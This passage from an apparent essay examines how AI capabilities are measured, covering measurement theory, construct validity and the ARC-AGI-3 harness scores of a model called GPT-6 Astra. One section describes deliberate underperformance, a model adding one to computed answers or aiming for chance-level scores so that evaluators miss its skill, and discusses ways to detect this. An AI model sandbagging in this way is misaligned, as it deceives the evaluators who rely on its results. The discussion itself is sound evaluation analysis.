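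A credit score combines facts about a borrower, such as missed payments and existing debts, using weights that a company has chosen. Giving more weight to debts can reverse the ranking of two borrowers, which a change of unit cannot do.

### Representing a property or serving a purpose

In *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science*, Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka (2025) place measurements on a continuum from "representational" to "pragmatic". Length and mass are at the representational end, since objects have them whether or not anyone measures them. Credit scores and school grades are at the pragmatic end, where people construct measurements to help them make decisions. Scientists can check a representational measurement against the physical world, but they can judge a pragmatic one only by whether it is useful.

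The word "representational" also has a stricter meaning, from a mathematical theory that Tal summarises. On this theory, measuring something means assigning numbers so that relations among the numbers match relations among the objects. When two rods are laid side by side, the longer one gets the larger number, and when they are joined end to end, the combined rod gets the sum of their numbers. Mineralogists can rank minerals by hardness, but they have no comparable way to combine the hardness of two minerals, so adding the hardness numbers means nothing.

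Temperature in degrees Celsius falls between these cases. Celsius is an interval scale, which means that equal differences in number represent equal differences in temperature. But 60°C is not twice as hot as 30°C, because zero is only the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, so its ratios are also meaningful.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes applying measurement theory to AI systems, starting from the relation "is at least as capable as". Numbers can represent this relation only if it satisfies certain conditions, including transitivity: if A is at least as capable as B, and B is at least as capable as C, then A must be at least as capable as C.

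This condition can fail easily. Suppose that "more capable" means "better on most tests", and that models A, B and C are tested on coding, mathematics and writing. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C in coding, C, A, B in mathematics, and B, C, A in writing. Then A beats B on two tests out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. No set of numbers can represent that relation. Averaging the marks would still produce a ranking, but it would rank the models by average mark, not by which is better on most tests.

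### Attributes that cause indicators, and attributes made of them

Psychologists and sociologists describe the contrast in terms of cause and effect. In a reflective model, the attribute causes the indicators. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives the example of mathematical skill, which causes a person's answer to the question of whether two plus two equals four. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* writes the model as *yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ*, where *yᵢ* is the result on one indicator, *η* is the hidden attribute, *λᵢ* is the strength of its effect on that indicator, and *εᵢ* is error. A thermometer fits this model because the temperature of the bath causes the height of the mercury.

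In a formative model, the indicators make up the attribute. A simple version is *C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃*, where *C* is the attribute, the *x*'s are the indicators and the *w*'s are their weights. The usual example is socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and occupational prestige. A person's degree is part of what the researchers mean by status, not evidence of a status the person already had.

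Measuring something by its causes is not enough to make it *formative*. Researchers can estimate hunger from the hours since a person's last meal, which cause it, but hunger is still a state of the person and not a sum of hours. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* sets such cases aside and separates harmless sums from troublesome ones. The labour force is the number of employed people plus the number of unemployed people, and no one argues about the weights because both are counts of people. Socioeconomic status is more troublesome because it adds together money, schooling and prestige, which share no unit.

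Researchers can choose the weights by convention, for example by counting all three ingredients equally, or fit them to an outcome. If one team fits the weights to life expectancy and another fits them to happiness, they can get quite different scores from the same three ingredients and call both socioeconomic status. Combining ingredients can also hide their separate effects. Total cholesterol includes two main types, HDL and LDL, which affect heart disease differently, so the effect of a rise in the total depends on which type has risen.

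### Four tests

These examples suggest four questions that anyone can ask of a quantity.

One question, drawn from the history of the thermometer, is whether independent instruments converge. Instruments are independent when they rely on different assumptions, as Perrin's and Millikan's did. Two credit scores may agree simply because they use the same payment records. Convergence can also mislead when instruments measure different things that rise together, as shoe size and reading ability do among young children.

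The two kinds of quantity also differ in whether everyone could be wrong after carrying out the agreed procedure correctly. Everyone who judged the temperature of well water by hand was wrong, and well-made mercury thermometers could all be wrong at 350°C. An inspector can operate a Rockwell machine badly, but if every inspector operates it properly, no further fact about Rockwell hardness could prove them all wrong.

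Under the formative model, dropping an indicator can change the quantity being measured. Socioeconomic status without income, for example, is a different quantity. If physicists threw away every alcohol thermometer, by contrast, they would lose some information about temperature but still mean the same thing by it.

Lastly, Thomson's work raises the question of whether the quantity appears in laws, especially laws about things that nobody used to set up the scale. The ratio of two absolute temperatures limits how much of its heat any engine running between them can turn into work, including engines not yet built in 1854.

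| Quantity | Do independent instruments converge? | Could everyone be wrong? | Does dropping an indicator change the subject? | Do laws hold of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes, wherever both rods and light can measure it | Yes | No | Yes, in geometry and mechanics |
| Temperature | Yes, after corrections | Yes | No | Yes, for gases, engines and the flow of heat |
| Rockwell hardness | Roughly, with other dent tests | No | Yes, a new load or tip makes a new scale | Only rough links to strength, which vary with the type of metal |
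| Poverty line at 60% of the median | For incomes, but not for the 60% | About incomes, but not about the 60% | Yes, for example if housing costs are left out | Nothing special happens at the line |
| Credit score | Partly, but often from shared records | About repayment, but not about the score | Yes for the score, no for the chance of repayment | Lower scores go with more defaults, because companies chose the weights for that |
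| Socioeconomic status | Only if researchers use similar ingredients and weights | About the ingredients, but not about the weights | Yes | Each ingredient has its own effects |

The answers for Avogadro's number are the same as for length. A credit score is harder to classify because people use it both as the output of a formula and as an estimate of the chance that a borrower will repay. The output is correct if the data and arithmetic are, but the estimate can still be badly wrong, which lenders will discover from how many borrowers repay. People also read a benchmark score in two ways, as a count of solved tasks and as a forecast.

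A quantity that seems natural by one test can still fail the others. In the eighteenth century, many natural philosophers thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, and some tried to calculate how far below freezing a body would contain none. They meant to describe something real and knew that they could be wrong. But William Irvine arrived at −900°F, Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace got results from −600°C to −14,000°C, and Dalton's ranged from −4,000°F to −11,000°F. These figures did not converge because there was no such fluid. Caloric was therefore neither a natural quantity nor an agreed one. The same may prove true of some AI abilities that people talk about as though each were a single hidden attribute.

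### Mixed cases

A fair objection is that most quantities are mixtures, such as official world time. Physicists define the second by the radiation of caesium atoms, but, as Isaac explains, no single clock supplies the time. It is an international average of many atomic clocks, with more weight given to those that have been steadier in the past. Inflation is also a mixture, because shop prices are a matter of record but statisticians decide how much each product counts towards the overall figure.

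*Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* argues that two categories of model, reflective (the parts are signs of one attribute) and formative (the parts are ingredients of a total), are insufficient because some indices combine both structures. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* examines an index built by counting words and concludes that its data cannot determine which of the two structures the index's six parts have. Intelligence researchers have mostly assumed a reflective model, and *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* argues that they should test that assumption.

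The objection shows that quantities cannot simply be sorted into two groups, but the four tests can still be applied to each part of a quantity separately, as the table does for the poverty line. When a government reports that poverty has fallen, readers can ask whether incomes rose or the line moved. Mixing fact and agreement is a problem mainly when people cannot tell which part has changed.

A number fixed by agreement need not be arbitrary, because people can have good reasons for a convention and can improve it. Tal gives the example of Regnault's colleagues, who could have chosen any thermometer as their standard. They chose the air thermometer because detailed experiments had shown that its readings were the most reproducible.

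Formative quantities can have good reasons behind them too. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* gives the example of a flying lemur's overall fit to its environment. Nothing about the animal shows how to add the size of its gliding membrane to the quality of its night vision. But if biologists want to predict survival, they can weight each trait by how well it predicts it. To predict reproduction, they would need different weights. The essay treats this as a virtue, since each total suits a stated purpose, and argues that problems arise only when people use one name for totals that serve different purposes.

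Under this defence, a biologist who wants to predict survival can be wrong about the weights, but no measurement can show that survival was the right thing to predict. The same limit applies to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which states that many scales rest on consensus and that nothing in principle prevents building scales of cognitive ability the same way. Consensus could give researchers a common scale for people and AI systems, but it could not by itself make all the tests on that scale measure the same thing.

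### AI benchmarks on the continuum

Alampara and colleagues place the benchmarks of their own field, materials science, on the continuum, though they call the result illustrative. They put collections such as MatBench, in which a model predicts physical properties of materials, near the representational end. They put question sets near the pragmatic end, including ChemBench, which they built to test what language models know about chemistry.

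ChemBench's developers gathered its questions from many sources, such as university exams, and acknowledge that they then found it hard to say which skills the questions measured. The ranking of models also changed with the scoring rule. For a later project, MaCBench, they wrote tasks to test specific hypotheses about models that handle images as well as text. They consider MaCBench closer to the representational end because its results support more definite conclusions about the model.

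Their placement of MatBench and similar collections needs a qualification. A material's band gap, the energy that an electron needs before it can carry current, is a natural quantity. A model's skill at predicting band gaps, however, depends on which materials somebody chose for the test. Alampara and colleagues calculate that 100 almost identical crystals may be equivalent to only about 14 independent ones. MP-20, a popular collection for generating crystals, contains only structures whose basic repeating unit has at most 20 atoms. A model could do very well on either set of crystals and fail with more complicated materials.

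Researchers can check the test against the natural quantity. Scientists calculated the band gaps in many datasets with a standard approximation that systematically underestimates them. A model that closely reproduces those figures has learned the error too, and laboratory measurements will reveal it. In terms of the four tests, everyone who trusted the benchmark could be wrong about the materials. Alampara and colleagues make the related point that most datasets both define what a test measures and are used to measure it.

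An AI capability would resemble temperature only if tests built by different people, with different kinds of tasks and different ways of scoring, put AI systems in the same order. The distances between systems would also have to match once researchers had converted the scores to a common scale. Correlations among existing benchmarks are relevant, but two tests can be correlated because they share questions, methods or training material.

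It would also have to be possible for a score to be wrong even when everyone had followed the rules of the test. This is already possible for single tasks in coding and mathematics, and the auditors found tests that rejected working programs. To show that a score for a whole capability was wrong, researchers would need evidence from outside the tests, just as Thomson used the work done by engines as evidence independent of thermometers. Removing a batch of tasks would have to make the estimate less precise without changing what was being measured. An index that averages coding, translation and medical knowledge is unlikely to meet this condition, because removing the translation tasks would leave it measuring a different set of skills.

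The hardest condition to meet is probably the need for a law. One candidate is that a system's chance of completing a task depends only on the gap between the system's capability and the task's difficulty. Psychologists use models of this form for exam questions. To count as a law in Thomson's sense, this relationship would have to predict results on tasks nobody used to set the scale, and for systems of very different design.

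Perrier gives several reasons why AI may be harder to measure than physical quantities such as temperature. Its attributes are many and poorly defined, the systems change over time, researchers can observe capabilities only indirectly, and performance varies with context. Some of these difficulties also arise with temperature. People can observe it only indirectly, and measurements of water's boiling point varied with the air pressure, the vessel and the dissolved air until people learned to specify these conditions.

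The number of attributes is a more serious difficulty, but it also has a precedent. Felt warmth never became a natural quantity because it depends on several things, including temperature, air speed and how well a material conducts heat. Physicists took until the middle of the eighteenth century to separate temperature from heat. "Coding ability" may likewise consist of several skills, some of them natural quantities like temperature and others that people will have to combine by agreement.

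## What it means for an AI system to have a capability

An AI system can have a capability, such as coding, without showing it, just as a pianist still knows how to play in a house with no piano. A language model that fails a test may lack the skill, or it may have misread a badly worded question, lost track of its earlier work, or refused because it was trained to. Telling these explanations apart requires some account of what it means to have a capability.

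In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin adapt an old analysis of human ability, on which people can do something if they would do it when they tried. They propose that a model can do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried".

Harding and Sharadin include the condition about trying because a model can give correct answers for the wrong reason. A model told to answer "57" to every question will get 23 + 34 right. They also cite work on BERT, an early language model that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words, and it did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

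### How a model can "try"

On this analysis, an output counts as an attempt at X if aiming at X explains it better than alternatives such as guessing or repeating remembered text, so a model doesn't need a will to attempt something. Harding and Sharadin suggest checking this by changing the question and seeing whether the output changes when, and only when, the change matters for X. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "+" becomes "plus". The model that always says "57" fails when the number changes. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 might say 57 once, but it will probably say something else when only the wording changes.

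A model can try to add and still get the wrong answer, so trying is different from succeeding. But the two checks alone would also count a model that multiplies instead. Given 23 + 34, it answers 782. Its answer changes to 816 when 23 becomes 24 and stays at 782 when "+" becomes "plus", so it passes both checks. To detect the multiplication, an evaluator needs a case that distinguishes it from addition, such as 22 + 35, where the sum is still 57 but the product falls to 770. So the evaluator has to think of the alternative explanation before testing for it.

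To test for a capability, the evaluator picks a set of questions and a standard of success, then runs the model under several sets of background conditions, including the prompt, the settings and the surrounding software. The evaluator discards every output that was not an attempt to answer. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions.

Harding and Sharadin don't attach a number to "reliably." They say that the threshold depends on the capability, and that for something harmful, such as producing hate speech, even one situation in which the model does it may be a concern. They also set no minimum for how many attempts must remain after an evaluator discards some. If an evaluator throws out 98 of 100 outputs and the other two are correct, the model has succeeded on every remaining attempt, but this is weak evidence. They warn against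 relying on such cases but leave the cut-off to the evaluator.

"Succeed" is just as open to interpretation. A change to a program can succeed by passing the tests or by satisfying the people who maintain the project, and these two standards often gave different results in METR's study.

Choosing a benchmark settles these questions in one way, but Harding and Sharadin argue that a benchmark cannot be part of the definition of a capability. Most capabilities, including very specific ones such as organising a particular person's calendar, have no benchmark, and people still have reasons to think that a model has or lacks them.

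### Four hard cases

If a model fails a task until someone rewords the prompt, then on this analysis it had the capability all along, provided that the new wording doesn't give away the answer. Succeeding under one favourable set of conditions is enough. Whether the model has the capability therefore depends on which wordings the evaluator allows. For a customer-service bot that offers a fixed menu of questions, only the wordings behind the menu count. Harding and Sharadin would say that such a bot may lack the ability in that deployment even though the model inside it has the ability in general.

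A model that succeeds only with tools is harder to judge, because whether it has the capability depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its trained network and treat everything around it as background conditions. Taken literally, this implies that a model can play grandmaster-level chess as soon as someone connects it to a chess program. They partly avoid this result by treating very elaborate surrounding software as part of a new model, and they admit that the boundary is largely a convention.

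When a model completes a task with a tool, the system as a whole clearly has the capability, but how much credit the model deserves depends on who made the tool. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, describes an example in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In one set-up, Astra could run code while it played unfamiliar games. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route-finding program, then added others for combat and for moving patrols. Writing these programs shows more capability in the model than using a finished maze-solver would. ARC Prize still treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter.

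A model that refuses a harmful task usually still has the capability to do it. Training on human preferences makes a model less likely to attempt such tasks, but Harding and Sharadin argue that it mostly doesn't reduce how well the model does them when it tries. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards of the released version, which refuses to write such attacks. An evaluator who tested the released version and counted refusals as failures could report a very low score. Evaluators can reasonably test either the underlying model or the released product.

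This answer has a problem if the training works perfectly. If no prompt could induce a model to write hate speech, it would seem wrong to say that the model can write it, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin accept that this case is a problem and mention a fix, which is to require that some action leading to the result be practically available to the model. They suggest measuring availability by the probability the model assigns to the relevant outputs, which would leave no sharp line between a model that refuses and one that can't.

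Harding and Sharadin do not discuss the last case, a model that fails on purpose. By their definition it has the capability, since it would succeed if it tried. But their behavioural test can give the opposite result. If the model works out each sum and then adds one, its answers change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording changes. The test therefore counts all its wrong answers as honest attempts.

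An evaluator can sometimes tell from a model's answers that it failed on purpose. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser gets about 25 right, and the chance of getting none right is less than one in a trillion. A model that scored zero would either know the answers or share a misconception with whoever wrote the wrong options. A cleverer model would aim for 25, or for the score of a weaker model, and its answers alone might not show that it was failing deliberately. Finding out whether it has the skill then depends on how hard the evaluator looks for conditions under which it does its best. One method is to train the model a little further. Harding and Sharadin count that as making a new model, but if very little training brings out a skill, they take this as indirect evidence that the old model already had it.

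### One model with two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from what information the model could retain.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions and aren't told the goal (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). They press one of a few keys or click on a cell, see what happens, and work out the rules over a series of increasingly difficult levels. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

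Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, the player's score is roughly *(h/a)²*, where *h* is the number of actions a typical successful human needed and *a* is the number the player used. If *h* is 10, a player who uses 20 actions gets 25% and one who uses 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The ARC Prize Foundation says that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games.

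ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model sees the game and writes a reply, and any notes in the reply carry over to later turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compresses the record when it gets too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

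OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. After every move, the harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

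ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different rows, but at maximum effort the gap is still 36 points. With the adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored higher than it had at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% result also cost less to run than the 62.7% result ($18,817 against $26,098). ARC Prize reports single runs rather than averages, so differences of a point or two within the adapter column may be chance.

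ARC Prize concluded that the harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through one neutral interface, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games through it. The adapter shows how well a model plays with the memory its developer built for it. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world.

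OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and said in a footnote that its harness changed two settings to better match real use and did not target the benchmark. Its results table compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, still an enormous improvement.

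TNW's headline goes too far, though. Sol had scored only 38.3% with the same two settings on the public games. The comparison is rough, because ARC Prize's own documents are inconsistent about whether those games are easier or harder than the semi-private ones it used for Astra. But if the harness were mainly responsible for Astra's score, it should have helped Sol more. The model and harness produced the 99.9% together, and nobody can separate how much each contributed.

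Harding and Sharadin would take the higher score as the better guide to what Astra can do. They argue that identical conditions don't make a comparison fair, because they may hold one model back more than another. The adapter also gives Astra no hints about the games, unlike the specialised harness that raised Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. The ARC Prize Foundation had cited that result as a reason to keep such harnesses off its official leaderboard.

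ARC Prize tries to use the same procedure for all test-takers, human or AI, and its own standard of fairness therefore also supports the adapter. A human player remembers what they were thinking a move ago, while a model in the Standard harness has only what it wrote down. The lower score still measures something useful, because to do well in the Standard harness a model has to predict what information it will need later and record it clearly. Astra is much better at this than Sol.

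### Does dependence on conditions make the benchmark a definition?

An operationalist could argue from the two scores that the benchmark defines the capability, because what a model can do depends on the test conditions, and the benchmark's makers choose those conditions.

A score that depends on the test setup can still be a fact about the system tested. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 70°C on the summit of Everest, and both are facts about water. ARC Prize decided what Astra could carry from one move to the next, but it did not decide whether Astra would then score 62.7% or 12%. "Astra scores 62.7% in the Standard harness" is true or false in the same way as a statement that water boils at a certain temperature at a given pressure.

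The choice of test conditions affects what people mean when they describe a capability without stating the conditions. People generally understand "Water boils at 100°C" to mean at normal atmospheric pressure. There are no agreed conditions for "Astra can solve ARC-AGI-3", so OpenAI and ARC Prize could report the same results and leave readers with different impressions. A widely used benchmark can define a capability in the weak sense that it supplies the conditions people take for granted.

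A law connects water's boiling points at different pressures, so a cook in the mountains can work out the local one, but no known law connects the scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. In the Standard harness, Astra even did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Liu and Han's results for coding harnesses suggest that such a law is unlikely to be found. A score reported without its conditions is therefore harder to interpret than a boiling point reported without its pressure.

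Tools cause a different problem. A tool can do part of a model's task, whereas air pressure only changes the temperature at which water boils. A result obtained with tools is still a fact, but about the model and tools combined.

Which test conditions should be standard depends on what the score is for. Someone comparing models has reason to want one neutral interface, which also makes it harder for a company to adjust the set-up to favor its own model. A customer should prefer the conditions of actual use, as OpenAI recommends, although a company has an obvious interest in recommending tests with its own settings. For a claim about human-level performance, the model's conditions should match those of the human testers, including their memory and lack of tools.

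A test of what a model could do at all should use the best conditions anyone can find, though someone may always find better ones. According to TNW, a harness from the chip company Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. So although a success can establish that a system has a capability, a failure shows only that nobody has found the right conditions yet.

What a system can do also depends on the time and money available. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) separates ARC-AGI-3 systems that ran offline on one graphics processor for nine hours from those that called commercial models without such limits. The first group's results are more relevant to a student who wants a program for a home computer, and the second group's to a company with a large budget.

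These reasons rule out some harnesses, though more than one remains acceptable. No purpose on this list would justify a harness that contained the solutions, or one whose settings nobody had recorded.

### Why a score needs a theory

Even with the conditions fixed, people can disagree about which ability a score reflects. The ARC Prize Foundation designed its games to test reasoning rather than perception, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* claims in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs the benchmark.

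In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that a score is evidence of capability only given a theory of what capability is. Most evaluators use such a theory without stating it. They average the marks, which amounts to classical test theory: *observed score = true score + random error*. Under item response theory, a hidden ability determines the chance of a correct answer to each question, so success on hard questions can count for more. Another kind of theory replaces the single ability with a list of skills. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. A more elaborate version lets some skills depend on others.

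All these theories come from the study of people, and they treat mistakes as random noise. Jo and Wilson object that a model's mistakes often shift systematically with wording, settings and context. They add a term for wording to each theory and assume that the effects of wording average out to zero over the natural ways of asking a question. Capability then depends on average performance, whereas Harding and Sharadin look for the best performance. Suppose a model reliably answers a question correctly in one wording out of four, and attempts it but fails in the other three. Its capability is 25% under the averaging theory, while Harding and Sharadin would say that it has the capability. Averaging also makes little sense for the two harnesses, because the mean of Astra's scores at maximum effort, about 81%, describes neither set-up.

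Jo and Wilson tested seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight tasks, each with reworded versions. The tasks included finding rhymes, judging causes, recommending films and spotting sarcasm. They then analysed the results under four theories to see how much the choice of theory matters. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order, though item response theory separated them more clearly. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on the sarcasm task as on a word-category task, but its estimated ability under item response theory was lower for sarcasm because those questions were easier.

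The two theories differed more in their estimates of particular skills. When the models did badly at recommending films, the only explanation available under the simpler theory was weak social reasoning. The more elaborate theory also included world knowledge, which could account for the failures instead, so the same answers led to a markedly higher estimate of the models' social reasoning.

The experiment gives good support for the claim that a skill score depends on a theory, but weaker support for any suggestion that rankings do. The models were also small, and Jo and Wilson chose how to map tasks to skills themselves, as a simple demonstration. They say that no theory is strictly better than the others and that each defines its own kind of capability. This seems close to Bridgman's view that different procedures define different concepts.

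But theories of capability can make predictions that turn out wrong. If the models failed to recommend good films because they knew too little about the world, they should do well on social questions that need no such knowledge. They should fail those questions too if the cause was poor social reasoning.

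## Whether different tests of one capability agree

If social reasoning is more than a score on one benchmark, another team's benchmark for social reasoning should rank models in roughly the same order. A benchmark for arithmetic should rank them differently, since otherwise there would be little reason to think either team had measured social reasoning in particular. Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same thing convergent validity, and weaker agreement between tests of different things discriminant validity.

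In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several traits by each of several methods, then checking whether the results agree more when the trait is the same or when the method is the same.

### A correlation table worked by hand

Suppose five models, A to E, take three coding tests and two translation tests. The instructions in Coding 3 are in Finnish. The table gives each model's rank, where 1 is the best.

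| Model | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Coding 3 | Translation 1 | Translation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The formula is *ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)*, where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. With five models, this simplifies to *1 − Σd²/20*. Coding 1 and Coding 2 differ only in their ranks for C and D, by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9.

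| | Coding 2 | Coding 3 | Translation 1 | Translation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Coding 2 | | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Coding 3 | | | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Translation 1 | | | | 0.9 |

Coding 1 and Coding 2 agree with each other but hardly at all with the translation tests, as one would expect if these two coding tests measure a separate ability. Coding 3 agrees with the translation tests instead. It seems to rank the models mostly by how well they read Finnish, which no one could have found out from the Coding 3 scores alone.

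If all ten correlations had been 0.9, the coding tests would have agreed closely, but there would have been no evidence that coding and translation are different abilities. Five models are also too few to prove much. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, five have a correlation of 0.9 or higher with any given order, so two unrelated tests would match this closely about 4% of the time.

### Three accounts of validity

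Psychologists disagree about what a table like this can establish. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to other constructs and to things people can observe, which they called a nomological network. In one theory, for example, reasoning might correlate with working memory (the ability to keep information in mind while using it), be unrelated to emotional intelligence, and help people continue number sequences. A test of reasoning is valid if its scores match the theory's predictions.

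On this account, the network as a whole defines reasoning, and no single test does. Changing the network therefore changes what "reasoning" means. This partly agrees with Bridgman, who held that two ways of measuring length define two different concepts, because two researchers with different networks also have different concepts of reasoning.

Samuel Messick (1989) and later Michael Kane held that researchers validate the inference they draw from a test score, not the test itself. Kane divided that inference into steps, which *Theory Trace Card* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI benchmarks. One step goes from the answers to a score, another from the sampled questions to all questions of that kind, and the last from the test to behaviour elsewhere.

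Suppose an empathy benchmark asks a model whether the writer of a message is sad or anxious. The scoring may be accurate, and new messages may give the same result. The claim that the model can recognise emotions in short messages would then need little more support. Concluding that the model would comfort someone in distress requires a further argument, because psychologists distinguish recognising an emotion from wanting to help. On this account, what people claim from the results matters more than whether the test defines empathy.

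In 2004, Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a stricter standard, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this standard. On their account, a test can never define the attribute it measures, because the attribute must exist before anyone tests for it. If the attribute does not exist, every test of it is invalid, however well the scores fit a theory.

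Coding 3 has a different fault under each of the three accounts. Its results conflict with a network like Cronbach and Meehl's, in which scores on different coding tests should correlate. Kane could accept the test as evidence of the ability to code from Finnish instructions and object only to a broader claim. Borsboom would object that the differences in scores are caused by differences in the ability to understand Finnish, not in the ability to code.

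### The case for networks

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2026) argues that AI researchers should adopt Cronbach and Meehl's account rather than Borsboom's, which he thinks is too demanding. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning. A strict follower of Borsboom could reply that nobody should speak of a model's capabilities until such a mechanism is found. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because people find words like "reasoning" useful for describing and predicting what models do.

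He complains that Messick and Kane offer little help in working out what the construct is. They also bring in the ethical and practical consequences of using a score, which makes it hard to say where anyone has established validity. Kane acknowledged that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them.

Freiesleben proposes starting with the network and then building the tests. For reasoning, he uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted map of human mental abilities with narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor called *g* at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of the task scores, which makes it partly a formative quantity. Researchers would then run many models and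 check whether reasoning scores rise with working memory and are independent of emotional intelligence. If not, they would have to revise the benchmarks or the network. AI researchers can easily give the same models dozens of tests, which psychologists struggle to do with people.

Borsboom mainly objects that a network can give a word a meaning without the word referring to anything real. He also doubts that many psychological terms have networks rich enough to pick out one attribute, and says that correlations "are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that the networks are poor because testing people is laborious. He adds that a real cause would produce correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition.

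He accepts that scores can meet a necessary condition even when there is no underlying attribute, and thinks the fit between theory and data would still partly justify using the human word. That is a defensible reason for saying "reasoning", but it no longer supports the claim that the benchmark has detected something in the model.

The objection from Kane's side is that a good network does not establish whether to let a model fill in tax forms. Freiesleben would require evidence that the scores predict success at the forms. He also concedes that his account will need to borrow from Messick and Kane when attention shifts to the legal and ethical uses of scores. That shift has begun, since benchmarks are already in the AI Act.

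The data can also contradict the network. Some studies suggest that a language model can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either the tests are poor or the human theory does not fit the model, and we can't tell which from the correlations alone. Freiesleben advises researchers to suspect the benchmarks first, which is sensible given how many faulty tasks the auditors found. But if researchers always did so, no result could count against the theory of human abilities, and that theory would define what "reasoning" means in a model. Freiesleben does allow that a network for models may eventually differ from the human one.

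### What benchmark makers check

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 paper by Deborah Raji and colleagues, criticised presenting benchmarks as tests of general ability. Any benchmark is a particular collection of tasks, so it cannot measure ability at everything. Five years later, Desai and colleagues still cite the paper for the complaint that benchmark makers often fail to specify what they are trying to measure.

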